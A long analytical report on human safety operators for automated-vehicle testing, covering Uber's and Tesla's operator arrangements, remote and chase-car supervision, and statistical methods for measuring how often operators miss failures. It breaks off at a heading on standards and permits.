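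Uber's equipment switched off the Volvo's emergency braking whenever the automated driving system was in control. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the Volvo's brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Two nominally independent observing systems may therefore interfere with each other. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which system should have priority, so that the emergency braking could stay on.

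Volvo simulated 20 variations of the Tempe crash. The system's braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them, and the car struck her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In the simulation, the system detected her at 50 metres and warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, 1.1 seconds before it braked.

The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system was meant to handle pedestrians. A physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, is more convincing. It used the same model of car at the same speed, with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. According to the NTSB, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. The NTSB said the standard system might have prevented or at least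 mitigated the crash, which seems about right.

The braking would probably have mattered more than the warning. At 44 mph, a driver warned 2.5 seconds before impact must begin full braking within about 1.4 seconds to stop in time. That is not much longer than the 0.87 seconds drivers took to brake for a conspicuous stop sign, and a person looking at a phone would first have to look up and work out what the alarm meant.

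Emergency braking isn't affected by boredom, but it deals with only some failures. It won't prevent the car from turning into the wrong lane or running a red light, and a system with only forward-facing sensors cannot help when the car reverses. Emergency braking might also make an operator less careful, as a colleague who seems reliable can. The case for keeping it on is still strong, because it can brake while both people in the car are looking elsewhere.

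### A monitor in the passenger seat

When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. This person was supposed to intervene when needed, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla's monitors sit in the driver's seat and supervise its driver-assistance system, Klender writes in *Tesla launches public Robotaxi rides in Austin with no Safety Monitor*.

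Press accounts describe where the Austin monitors sat more clearly than what they could do. Someone in the passenger seat may be able to grab the wheel but cannot properly reach the brake pedal, so they would need a button or a touchscreen command to stop the car. Engadget reports that Tesla's newer Cybercab gives passengers a stop button and an option to pull over, but the Austin monitors may not have had the same controls.

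A stop button protects people only if the car brakes hard enough. If a monitor presses it when the car is travelling at 25 mph, the car would stop in about 7 metres with the braking measured in Tempe, but would need about 21 metres with a gentle stop at 3 metres per second squared. The extra 14 metres is about as far as the car would travel if the monitor took another 1.2 seconds to react. A command to pull over could be even worse in an emergency, because it leaves the steering and braking to the software that has just failed.

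Tesla removed its monitors in stages. It began testing in Austin with nobody in the front seats in December 2025, and in January 2026 it gave the public a few rides without a monitor, though most of the fleet still carried one. In July, Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) noted that Tesla had not yet used faster routes without someone in the car. By 20 August, the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors, according to Bonk (2026) in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

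### What happened with Tesla's monitors aboard

Developers must report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA. Tesla was the only operator that withheld the description of every crash, until it released all 17 descriptions in May 2026. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces them. A monitor was present in every crash, and the average speed was about 6 mph.

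In eight of the crashes, another road user ran into the Tesla, often while it was stationary. A monitor can do little to prevent a truck from hitting the car from behind at a stop sign. In two others, a remote driver was controlling the car. The remaining seven happened while the automation was driving.

| What the car hit under automated control | Speed |
|---|---|
| A dog that ran into a junction | 27 mph |
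| The hitch of a parked trailer, with a side mirror | 18 mph |
| A curb, while pulling over with a punctured tyre | About 17 mph |
| A metal chain across a car-park entrance | 6 mph |
| A parked tow truck, with the left mirror | 4 mph |
| A curb, while reversing into a parking space | 2 mph |
| A wooden electricity pole, while reversing | 1 mph |

A monitor could hardly have prevented the contact with the dog or the puncture. The other five contacts were with stationary objects, mostly at speeds where an attentive person with a brake should have been able to stop. Judging the clearance was probably harder. Someone in the right-hand seat cannot easily judge how close the left mirror is to a truck, and would have to turn round to see a pole behind the car. Automatic braking like Volvo's might not have helped either, since it is not designed to detect chains and poles.

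Like any crash record, the list leaves out collisions the monitors prevented. It also does not show where the monitors were looking or whether they tried to stop the car.

Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* adds details about the two crashes under remote driving. In July 2025, a car stopped at the side of the street and would not continue, so the monitor requested support. A remote driver took over, turned left across the street, mounted the curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury. In January 2026, a monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote driver drove the car into a construction barricade at 9 mph.

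The monitors' requests suggest they could not, or were not supposed to, drive the cars themselves. Accounts differ on where they were sitting. O'Kane (2026), in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*, puts a monitor behind the wheel in both cases, while Klender says Austin's monitors had sat in the passenger seat since the launch. The crash descriptions record only that a monitor was present.

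In the July crash, the car started from a standstill and crossed to the other side of the street, which must have taken at least a couple of seconds. The monitor may have had no effective brake, reacted too late, or assumed that the remote driver knew what they were doing. The monitor and remote driver do not act as two observers if each expects the other to be in charge. Tesla could reduce this risk by specifying who has control during a remote manoeuvre and giving the monitor a stop command that overrides the remote driver.

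### Driving and advising from a distance

A person at a distance can drive a car, advise its software, or act as a remote safety operator, who watches continuously and takes over only when something goes wrong. Koopman warns in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that remote safety operators face both communication delays and the complacency that any operator can develop with a reliable car.

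The link to a remote operator delays both the picture sent to the operator and the command sent back. Suppose these delays total 0.25 seconds. A car at 25 mph (about 11.2 metres per second) would travel about 2.8 metres in that time, and further while the operator reacts. A real link may be faster or slower, and its delay may vary from moment to moment.

The extra distance can matter a lot at the end of a stop. The table below assumes that the car would otherwise have stopped just short of an obstacle, braking as hard as the Volvo could in Tempe.

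| Speed | Distance covered in 0.25 seconds | Distance needed to stop | Speed at impact because of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 1.1 m | 1.1 m | 10 mph |
| 25 mph | 2.8 m | 6.9 m | 16 mph |
| 44 mph | 4.9 m | 21.4 m | 21 mph |

At 10 mph, the car covers the entire stopping distance during the delay, so it hits the obstacle without slowing down. Driving slowly still makes remote control safer, because an impact at 10 mph is usually mild and a slower car gives the operator more time. O'Kane reports that Tesla told lawmakers it allows remote driving only below 10 mph, mainly to move a car promptly out of a compromising position.

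The delay alone may not explain Tesla's crashes. At 9 mph a car travels only a metre in a quarter of a second, and the barricade was straight ahead. A remote driver also sees only what the cameras show, and may join at short notice without knowing how the car got into trouble. In May 2026 another Tesla remote driver, helping a car out of a dead-end road in Houston, drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Crash reports leave out interventions that went well, which limits the significance of Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in Tesla's reports ended in a collision. Tesla does not publish how often its remote drivers take over, so their crash rate cannot be calculated.

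Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote staff had never driven its vehicles. The staff offer guidance that the software can accept or reject. According to Electrek, the one exception is that a specially trained employee can make a stuck car creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo said it had used this only in training.

A car's ability to reject bad remote advice is a useful safeguard, but it sometimes fails. In January 2024, a Waymo car ran a red light after a remote employee gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider, who had a green light, fell, presumably while reacting to the car. No injuries were reported. Koopman argues from such cases that a remote person's role should be judged by whether their decisions can hurt someone, not by whether they have a steering wheel. Someone who tells the software that a light is green, or that a shape in the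 road is only a shadow, is making a driving decision.

Remote assistance also depends on the software requesting help and waiting for a reply. Koopman gives the example of a Cruise robotaxi that struck a pedestrian, misclassified the type of crash and sent an alert to its remote centre. It began to pull over without waiting for a reply and dragged the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath. An assistant who responds only to requests also cannot catch mistakes the software fails to detect, because it will not request help with them.

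### One remote operator for several vehicles

Remote supervision saves money mainly when one person is responsible for several cars, but each car then gets less attention. If a remote operator divides their time equally among four cars, and catches 90% of failures in the car they are watching but none in the other three, they catch only 22.5% overall. Alarms would help, but only with failures they detect, and the operator would still have to understand an unfamiliar scene. If that takes five seconds, a car at 25 mph travels another 56 metres.

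Answering requests from stationary cars is more manageable, though some requests will coincide. If each of ten cars needs two minutes of help an hour, at unrelated times, there is about a 26% chance that when one car needs help, at least one other already does. A shared cause, such as a power cut that knocks out traffic lights across a district, could also leave all ten cars stuck at once.

A car can wait for a remote operator if it detects the problem and can stop somewhere safe. An early test vehicle that may swerve or fail to brake without warning needs constant monitoring, preferably by an operator at the wheel, where control doesn't depend on a remote connection. Koopman similarly recommends a safety driver in the vehicle for situations that neither the software nor a remote driver can handle.

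### A second car behind the first

When Tesla began offering rides without a monitor in January 2026, the monitors seem to have moved to another car. Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’*, cites a passenger's video that showed at least one car following the robotaxi. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* suggests that people in the following car might take remote control or intervene in some other way, but adds that nobody had officially confirmed the car's purpose.

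A chase car is poorly placed to prevent a frontal collision. At 25 mph, a car following two seconds behind is about 22 metres back, and the robotaxi hides much of what is immediately in front of it. The people in the chase car may not see a pedestrian who steps off the kerb there until the robotaxi brakes or fails to brake. If they have a wireless stop control, it adds a delay. The chase car's driver is also busy driving, so a second person would have to do most of the watching.

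A chase car could be more useful after the robotaxi has stopped. Someone from the chase car could walk over and drive a stuck robotaxi manually instead of leaving it to a remote driver. The chase car could also shield the robotaxi from traffic behind. In five of Tesla's 17 crashes, another vehicle hit the rear of the robotaxi. A chase car following closely might have prevented some of these crashes, though perhaps by being hit instead.

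### Injuries to the people on board

TechCrunch found more injuries than the 11 at Waymo's contractor in 2025. In September 2026, SlashGear counted at least 24 injuries among Waymo and Zoox test drivers across 2024 and 2025, while Engadget referred to dozens in 2025 alone. Both articles rely on TechCrunch, so the difference may come from loose wording.

The injuries included sprains and whiplash. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that did not exist. Zoox contractors also said the software sometimes shut down and stopped the car abruptly. Engadget notes that the records are incomplete, largely because OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, has narrow reporting rules. It adds that injuries at Zoox reportedly continued through 2026. Without the number of hours worked, readers cannot tell from the totals whether the job is more dangerous at Waymo or Zoox.

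Tesla described two minor injuries in its crash reports. In one case, a monitor sought a medical evaluation after an SUV rear-ended a car moving forward at 2 mph. The other injury happened in the remote-driving crash into the fence. That car had no passengers, so the injured person was presumably the monitor.

Sudden stops can injure people in the car, and adding a co-driver roughly doubles the number exposed. A co-driver looking down at a laptop may also be less prepared for a stop than an operator watching the road. Remote operators avoid this risk, but moving operators out of the car weakens the protection for pedestrians and other drivers, who have not agreed to take part in the test. It would be better to first fix the false alarms that cause unnecessary stops, though a developer that makes the car brake less readily must ensure that it still brakes for real hazards.

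### Why crash rates cannot rank the arrangements

A company's crash rate depends on its software as well as its crew, and companies choose their crews partly according to how often they expect the car to fail. Comparing crash rates is therefore not enough to determine which safety-operator arrangement works best.

A policy like Waymo's in 2018 could make a better crew look worse. In the example for that policy, the cars with pairs have four missed failures per million miles. If the lone operators in the validated cars miss one failure in 10, those cars have only one missed failure per million miles. The lone operators would therefore look better in a comparison of crash rates, even though they miss 2.5 times as large a share of failures as the pairs do.

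Streets and speeds also differ. A car that spends its day in slow city traffic may have many minor collisions and few serious injuries, while one on faster roads may have the opposite record. Tesla's monitors sit in different seats in Austin and the Bay Area, but comparing their crash records would not isolate the effect of the seat, because the cities also differ. In California, the monitor is legally driving a car with driver assistance, so the crashes may also fall under different reporting rules.

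The crash rate in Fortune (2026) depends heavily on which events are counted. The article divides an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin by 14 crashes, or one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla's own figure for an average driver is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis appear to crash four times as often. However, the robotaxi count includes events that a private driver might never report, such as a pedicab brushing the mirror of a stationary car.

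Fortune's mileage estimate may also be too low. It builds on a figure for paid miles, but at least nine of the 17 crashes that Tesla later described happened with no passenger on board. If the estimate leaves out driving between paid rides, and that was a third of all driving, the fleet drove 1.2 million miles, or about 86,000 miles per crash. That would still be worse than Tesla's figure for human drivers, but by a much smaller margin. These figures don't show whether a monitor in the driver's seat would have done better.

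A fair comparison would assign crews at random to cars with the same software on the same routes. If cars under one arrangement crashed every 57,000 miles and cars under another crashed half as often, a developer would need about 2.6 million miles with each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. That is more than three times Fortune's estimate of the mileage for the whole Austin fleet. Even then, many of the crashes would be ones that no crew could have prevented.

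### The arrangements side by side

Until someone runs such a trial, the best way to compare the arrangements is by what each person can see and do. The delays in the table do not include the observer's reaction time. They include the figures assumed above, so they indicate the size of the problem and do not describe any particular company's equipment.

| Arrangement | Who can act, and with what | Added delay | What it cannot catch |
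|---|---|---|---|
| One operator at the wheel | The operator, with steering and brakes | None | Failures during a lapse of attention, or that leave too little time |
| Operator and co-driver | The operator, with steering and brakes; the co-driver can only warn | For a warning, the time to speak and at least 0.9 seconds for the operator to brake | Sudden failures that the operator misses, and hazards hidden from both |
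| Monitor in the passenger seat | The monitor, with a stop command if the car has one | About 1.2 seconds at 25 mph if the command triggers only a gentle stop | Failures that require steering, and small gaps on the far side of the car |
| Remote operator watching one car | The remote operator, with steering and brakes over a link | About 0.25 seconds, or 2.8 metres at 25 mph | Hazards outside the cameras' view, and any failure while the link is down |
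| Remote operator for several cars | The remote operator, advising or driving one car at a time | The link delay, plus perhaps several seconds to understand the scene | Silent failures in the cars that the operator is not watching |
| Chase vehicle | People in the car behind, with a wireless stop control if they have one | The link delay, plus the time lost to a blocked view | Hazards hidden by the test car |
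| Emergency braking, added to any of these | The machine, with brakes only | No human reaction time, but it waits until a collision is close | Objects it does not recognise, wrong turns, red lights and most contacts while reversing |

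## Measuring how often operators and observers miss a failure

A developer can work out an observer's delays and blind spots from the car's layout, but has to measure how often the observer misses a failure. The developer cannot get this rate from the test log, because the log omits failures that nobody noticed and that caused no crash.

Suppose a car fails hazardously 100 times. Its operator catches 95 of the failures and misses five, one of which causes a crash. In the other four, a pedestrian steps back or another driver swerves, and the operator never notices the failure. The log contains only the 95 interventions and the crash, so the operator seems to miss about 1% of failures instead of 5%. An operator who missed half of the failures would log fewer interventions, which would make the car look better.

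A developer can stage failures and count how many the operator catches, film the operator to see whether they are watching, or compare the logs of two observers who watched the same drive separately. Simulating what would have happened after a takeover does not help measure missed failures, because the simulation has to start from a takeover.

### Staging failures on a closed course

A seeded failure is one the developer introduces on purpose, under controlled conditions, to test whether the operator catches it. The developer knows how many failures it seeded, so it can count the misses, including those where the operator sees the problem but brakes too late.

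The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends exercises of this kind as part of training. Trainees first learn how the car normally behaves, on a closed course where actors play the other road users. Trainers then put the car in situations it cannot handle, or run it in a degraded state, and the trainee must take over. A simulator can replace the course for scenarios that might injure someone. Qualified operators should repeat the exercises in refresher training, because they rarely use these skills on the road.

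The guidance uses seeded failures to teach and assess operators, but it does not specify how many an operator should face or what share they may miss. A short test is weak evidence that an operator rarely misses failures, because someone who misses one in five still has a 33% chance of catching every failure in a test of five.

### How many seeded failures a developer needs

Suppose an operator misses each failure with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of catching *n* failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, this chance falls below 5% once *n* reaches 299. This is why, as claimed earlier, about 300 catches in a row show with 95% confidence that the miss probability is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, the number of catches in a row needed is three divided by the miss probability the developer wants to rule out.

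Because a single miss defeats this claim, many good operators would fail the test. If the developer plans a longer test in advance, it can allow one miss in 473 failures or two in 628.

| Operator's true miss probability | Chance of passing with 299 failures and no misses | Chance of passing with 628 failures and up to two misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 200 | 22% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 97% |

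An operator who misses one failure in 200 is twice as good as the claim requires, but would probably fail either test.

A developer can spread the failures over many operators, for example by testing 30 people on ten each. The result is then the group's average miss rate, which can hide a dangerous operator. If one of the 30 missed a fifth of failures and the others missed none, the average would be 0.7%, which is below 1%. That operator would have about an 11% chance of catching all ten failures in their test.

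### Fictional threats in airport X-rays

Airport security has an established way to test screeners during ordinary work. Threat-image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described the technology as American airports were preparing to adopt it. The software could also insert an image of an entire fictional bag. It recorded each screener's responses, and the Federal Aviation Administration planned to use them to judge security teams. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that many countries now require the technology.

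In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed almost 1.2 million projected images of fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 3% of bags had one. Screeners knew the system was monitoring them, but not which bags would contain a fictional threat. When they suspected a threat, they pressed a button, and the system immediately showed whether it was fictional. If it was, they had to inspect the bag again without the projected image.

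The images vary in difficulty, so a screener's score over a short period depends partly on luck. Buser and colleagues therefore estimated the scores' reliability, the share of the variation between scores that comes from real differences between people. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum for a first indication, if screeners missed more than 10% of the images on average. A standard formula, which fitted the airport's data, implies that a reliability of 0.8 takes about 170 images and 0.9 takes about 390. Those levels are more suitable if a poor score has consequences for the screener. Screeners at the airport averaged about 1,650 images each, so an airport can reach both levels.

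Airports can use fewer than 299 images because they want to know which screeners are weaker, whereas a developer wants to show that misses are very rare. Ranking safety operators might take more than 100 failures per operator, because people who catch nearly everything have scores too close to tell apart.

The airport scores also predicted how well screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This check mattered because screeners in the study by Riz à Porta and colleagues had judged about a third of the projected images unrealistic. An earlier comparison with covert tests, which Buser and colleagues cite, found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another. A developer should similarly check whether operators' closed-course scores predict how well they supervise on the road, though it cannot run a covert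 test there by sending a pedestrian in front of a test car.

Projection would be hard to copy in a car. Software can add a gun to the image of a bag because the screener sees the contents only on a screen, but an operator looks at the road through a windscreen. The technique might suit remote operators, who watch video, but a projected pedestrian could hide a real one. The car would also stop needlessly unless the software recognised that the operator had braked for a projected image.

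### Operators who expect a test

An operator on a closed course knows that something is about to go wrong. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) studies the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare, and cites evidence that it affects baggage screeners, radiologists and drivers looking for road hazards. Deliberately introducing failures makes them less rare, so it may improve the performance it is supposed to measure.

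In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. In one part of the session, the researchers added 50 extra trials with feedback. For some students, these trials were scattered through the task and all contained a T. For others, they came together in the middle and half contained a T. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials than they did without the extra trials, and false alarms stayed rare. Later experiments suggested that the benefit came from students believing that targets were more common, and that feedback alone was not enough. The benefit also depended on how often the extra trials contained the letter students were searching for.

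Seeding can therefore make operators safer, but a miss probability measured while failures are frequent will probably be too low for operators who rarely encounter one. If a developer mostly seeds jaywalkers, operators may get better at spotting jaywalkers but no better at noticing a car drift out of its lane.

Knowing that they are being watched also affects how people perform. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants detected more targets overall when a camera recorded them, although they still missed more of the rare ones. Operators who know they are being assessed have a reason to concentrate that they lack on an ordinary day.

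Testing operators with realistically rare failures takes a long time. At one failure every 1,000 miles and 150 miles a shift, one operator would need about 2,000 shifts to encounter 300 failures, or eight years of full-time work. A developer with 100 operators could instead give each three failures, at unpredictable times, over 20 long shifts in a simulator. This would provide little information about any individual but might give a fair estimate for the group. Because drivers take over faster with practice, the first failure each operator encounters is probably the most informative.

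### Seeding on public roads

A developer could test operators without warning by seeding failures during real test drives, but the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium says that fault-injection evaluations should never take place on public roads. Unlike missing a fictional bomb in airport screening, missing a seeded failure to brake could cause a crash.

If operators missed one failure in 100, a test with 299 seeded failures would have a 95% chance of including at least one miss. A test large enough to expose poor supervision this way would therefore be likely to cause a crash or near-crash.

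A backup system that takes over when the operator does not could make seeding failures safer. But it would have to wait until the last moment to give the operator all the available time, and then work almost every time. Developers with such a system would do better to keep it on throughout the test programme, as Uber eventually did with Volvo's emergency braking.

### Cameras that watch the operator

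Cameras can monitor operators on every ordinary shift if a person or software reviews the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used its footage to identify 18 operators who had broken its phone rule, according to the NTSB. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a vehicle.

We cannot tell from the 18 cases how common phone use was. Uber's checks were infrequent and usually followed a report, and the company recorded only the checks that found a violation. The operators it checked were presumably more likely than their colleagues to have used a phone, but violations by operators whom nobody reported could easily have gone unseen. A clean record was therefore weak evidence of good behaviour. The Tempe operator, for example, had no reprimands and had earned a reward for her performance in the last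 quarter of 2017.

Random checks would not depend on a colleague's report. Suppose an operator uses a phone on one shift in five, and a manager reviews one full, randomly chosen shift each month. The manager has about a 67% chance of discovering the phone use within five months. If the manager reviews one shift a week instead, the chance rises to about 99%. Random checks also let the developer estimate how often operators use phones, as long as it records the checks that find nothing.

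Software can examine all the footage. After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator has looked away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends that such systems also check whether the operator's hands are near the wheel, and that the developer periodically review the recordings if a system has no live warnings.

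A warning about one long glance may come too late to prevent a crash during that glance. The Tempe operator looked down about six seconds before impact. If a chime had sounded three seconds later, she would have had 0.9 seconds to look up, notice the pedestrian and start braking in time to stop, based on the NTSB's stopping time, or about 1.9 seconds based on the stopping distance. The braking movement alone could take nearly all of the shorter time. A chime could have been more useful earlier in the trip, when, according to the NTSB, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same section of road.

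### Scoring attention

*Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* describes a system that compares where the operator's head points with what the car has detected nearby. Timing glances alone would not show whether the operator missed anything important. Seven people in Sydney took turns as safety drivers, for a total of 25 laps. An infrared camera tracked how far they turned their heads, while the car's cameras and lidar located pedestrians and vehicles up to 15 metres ahead and 10 metres to either side.

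The researchers mainly examined a turn at a busy T-junction. They counted an object as observed if it lay in a narrow band around the direction the person's head was facing, and gave it half weight if it lay just outside that band. They then used k-means, an algorithm that groups similar cases, to label each lap as regular or low attention based on the percentages of vehicles and pedestrians the person observed.

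Fifteen laps were labelled as regular attention and 10 as low attention. All seven people had regular attention on their first lap, and five had at least one low-attention lap later. This fits automation complacency, but the sample is tiny, and one person who drove seven laps seems to account for half of the low-attention laps.

The labels are also relative, because k-means set to find two groups will find two even when everybody is attentive. The researchers seeded no failures, so they could not check whether people missed more on the low-attention laps. At 25 mph, a car covers 15 metres in 1.3 seconds, so the system starts counting an object ahead only when the operator should already have noticed it. It also counts only the objects that the car detects. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian and the operator doesn't look at them, the operator's score stays the same, although this is when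 the pedestrian most needs the operator.

Even a perfect record of where operators look would measure attention, which is only a proxy for detecting failures. If failures are equally likely whether or not the operator is watching:

miss probability = share of time looking away × chance of a miss while looking away + share of time watching × chance of a miss while watching

A camera can measure how much of the time an operator looks away, but not how likely they are to miss a failure while looking away or while watching. Suppose an operator looks away 5% of the time and misses every failure that happens then. If they also miss 3% of failures while watching, they miss about 8% overall, and a camera system that halves the time they look away reduces this to about 5%. If they instead miss 28% while watching, the share of test-track drivers who crashed while looking at the obstacle, they miss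 about 32% overall, and halving the time they look away reduces this only to about 30%.

Trained operators should do better than those drivers, but a developer would still need seeded failures to find out whether its attention scores predict misses. It could score operators' attention during a simulator session and compare the scores with which failures they caught.

### Comparing two separate logs

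If two observers watch the same drive and keep separate logs, the overlap between the logs can indicate how many failures neither of them noticed. Biologists estimate the size of wild animal populations in much the same way. They catch, mark and release some animals, then check what share of a second catch is marked. The calculation is called the Lincoln–Petersen estimate.

Suppose the first observer logs 40 failures, the second logs 30, and 24 appear in both logs. The first observer caught 24 of the second observer's 30, or 80%. If those 30 are a fair sample of all the failures, the first observer caught about 80% of the total as well. The total is therefore about 40 divided by 0.8, which is 50. In general:

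estimated total = failures in the first log × failures in the second log ÷ failures in both

The two observers' logs contain 46 different failures out of an estimated 50, so about four went unseen. The calculation also estimates how often each observer failed to detect a failure. The first observer missed 20%, and the second, who logged 24 of the 40 failures the first observer logged, missed 40%. The calculation does not show whether either observer could have acted in time.

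With so few failures, chance has a large effect on the overlap. A standard formula for the sampling error gives a range of roughly zero to nine unseen failures in this example. More driving would narrow the range.

The estimate assumes that the two observers miss failures independently. If they don't, more driving won't correct the estimate. Suppose there are 60 failures. Each observer sees 95% of the 40 easy ones and 20% of the 20 hard ones, and neither influences the other. Each logs 42 failures on average, and about 37 appear in both logs.

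| | Estimate from the logs | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Total failures | About 48 | 60 |
| Failures that neither observer saw | About 1 | About 13 |
| Each observer's miss probability | 12% | 30% |

Both logs consist mostly of failures that are easy to notice, so they overlap heavily and make the observers look thorough. The calculation doesn't include the hard failures that neither person saw. Some failures are hard for everyone to notice, so a developer should treat the estimate of missed failures as a minimum unless it has reason to think that its observers find different failures hard to notice.

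If the two observers find different failures hard to notice, the estimated total can be too high. Suppose that, of 60 failures, 20 are hard only for the first observer, 20 are hard only for the second, and 20 are easy for both. Each observer logs 42, but only about 26 appear in both logs, so the estimated total is about 69. An overestimate is less worrying than an underestimate, since it makes the observers look worse than they are.

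Separating the easy failures from the hard ones would remove the bias in the first example, because the formula gives the right answer within each group. A developer could make separate estimates for day and night, or for different types of failure. But the hard group would contain little data. With 20 hard failures that each observer sees 20% of the time, there is a 44% chance that no failure appears in both logs, in which case the formula would divide by zero. A developer would need about 250 hard failures to expect ten in both logs.

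### Keeping the logs separate

In a test car, the operator's interventions can bias the comparison. When the operator brakes, the second observer learns that something has happened and may log a failure they would otherwise have missed. If this adds six failures from the operator's log to the second log in the original example, the second log has 36 entries, 30 of them shared, and the estimate of unseen failures falls from four to two. Observers who talk to each other would cause the same problem.

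The second observer could press a button as soon as they notice a failure, and engineers could ignore any press made after the operator acts. This may overcorrect, because the second observer might have noticed the failure a moment later without seeing the operator act. It would be easier to show the second observer recorded clips that end before each takeover, mixed with similar clips in which nothing went wrong. However, watching clips is different from sitting through a whole shift.

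False alarms push the estimate in the opposite direction. If the second observer logged six extra events that were not failures, and the first observer logged none of them, the estimated total would rise from 50 to 60. Engineers can avoid this by checking every entry against the vehicle's recordings before they compare the logs. They also have to decide when two entries describe the same failure, which is easier if both have accurate times.

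### Estimates from sensors and displays

Engineers have applied the same reasoning to vehicle sensors. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) cites research on whether sensor reliability can be assessed without a reference truth, an independent record of what was there.

*Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the dashboard display that is supposed to show drivers when a car with lane-keeping assistance cannot detect the lane markings. The researchers had no reference truth for when the markings were hard to detect, so they compared three imperfect signals: the display, the confidence of a separate camera system monitoring the same road, and strong steering by the driver. They then used a model to estimate the detection and false-alarm rates that would best explain how often the signals agreed.

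From about 37,000 seconds of driving, mostly in difficult conditions, the model estimated that the display reported only 47% of the seconds in which the markings were hard to detect. The separate camera system reported 80% of those seconds, and strong steering followed in 29% of them. With a third signal, the model could also estimate false alarms, which is not possible from two logs alone.

Adding the third signal did not remove the need to assume that errors were independent. A scene that is difficult for one camera may also be difficult for another, and three signals are too few to measure how strongly their errors are linked. Yang and colleagues therefore assumed several strengths of correlation, and the display's estimated detection rate fell to between 39% and 45%. Shared errors had inflated the earlier estimate, as they would for two human observers. The drop was modest, but it could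 be larger for people in a test car.

None of the vehicle research cited here uses the method on human observers, so there is no direct evidence of how large the bias would be. A developer could learn something about it by combining the logs with seeded failures. Suppose two observers each log four failures of one hard-to-spot type on the road, and each catches 20% of such failures in closed-course tests. The road drives probably contained about 20 of them, even if the two logs have none in common. If the observers are more alert on the course than on the road, this estimate will be too low. For example, if they catch 40% on the course, the calculation gives only ten failures, so the result is still a minimum.

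## Checking whether a test programme is sound

A developer that tests on public roads must show that the car and its operator together keep the risk to the public acceptably low, and that the test results predict how the car will behave when nobody can intervene. Evidence for one claim may be of little use for the other. An operator who catches every failure protects the public, but the crash record then won't show what the software would have done alone. It is also possible that a car was dangerous to test even though it later drives well without an operator.

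### A safety case for testing with an operator

For the claim about public risk, Koopman and Osyk outline a safety case with three parts. The operator must be alert and able to respond in time, the operator must manage failures adequately, and the software's failures must be ones a person can handle. A developer needs evidence for all three.

| What the developer has to show | Evidence that would support it | What developers publish |
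|---|---|---|
| The operator is alert and can respond in time | Random video checks, records of hours and breaks, measured response times | Policies, such as Waymo's fatigue framework, but few results |
| The operator manages failures adequately | The miss probability, from seeded failures | Apparently nothing |
| The failures are ones a person can handle | Counts of failures by type, with the time each one left | Partial lists, such as Waymo's contacts from 2019 and 2020 |

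The biggest gap is the lack of a miss probability, the chance that an operator fails to intervene when needed. Schwall and colleagues write that Waymo picks operators with good driving records, trains them in defensive driving and monitors them for drowsiness. They expect these operators to avoid collisions better than ordinary drivers do, but give no measurements. This expectation needs testing, because people in a simulator experiment by Lee and colleagues reacted later when supervising than when driving by hand.

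A test may be able to verify that an operator meets the required miss probability. Kalra and Paddock's RAND Corporation study *Driving to Safety* gives a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in the United States, or one every 526,000 miles. If a test car fails hazardously once every 10,000 miles and every missed failure causes a reported crash, the operator can miss at most about one failure in 53 to match human drivers. Catching roughly 160 seeded failures in a row would show a miss rate this low with 95% confidence, although operators probably do better on a closed course than on an ordinary shift.

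Uber's programme in 2018 would have struggled to make any part of this safety case, from the operator's attention to the software's handling of jaywalkers. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the risks of its software's limitations and that it lacked staff with a background in safety management. A written safety case might have forced somebody to explain what would happen when a pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk, but it would not have helped if Uber had simply asserted that the operator would brake.

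### Standards and permits

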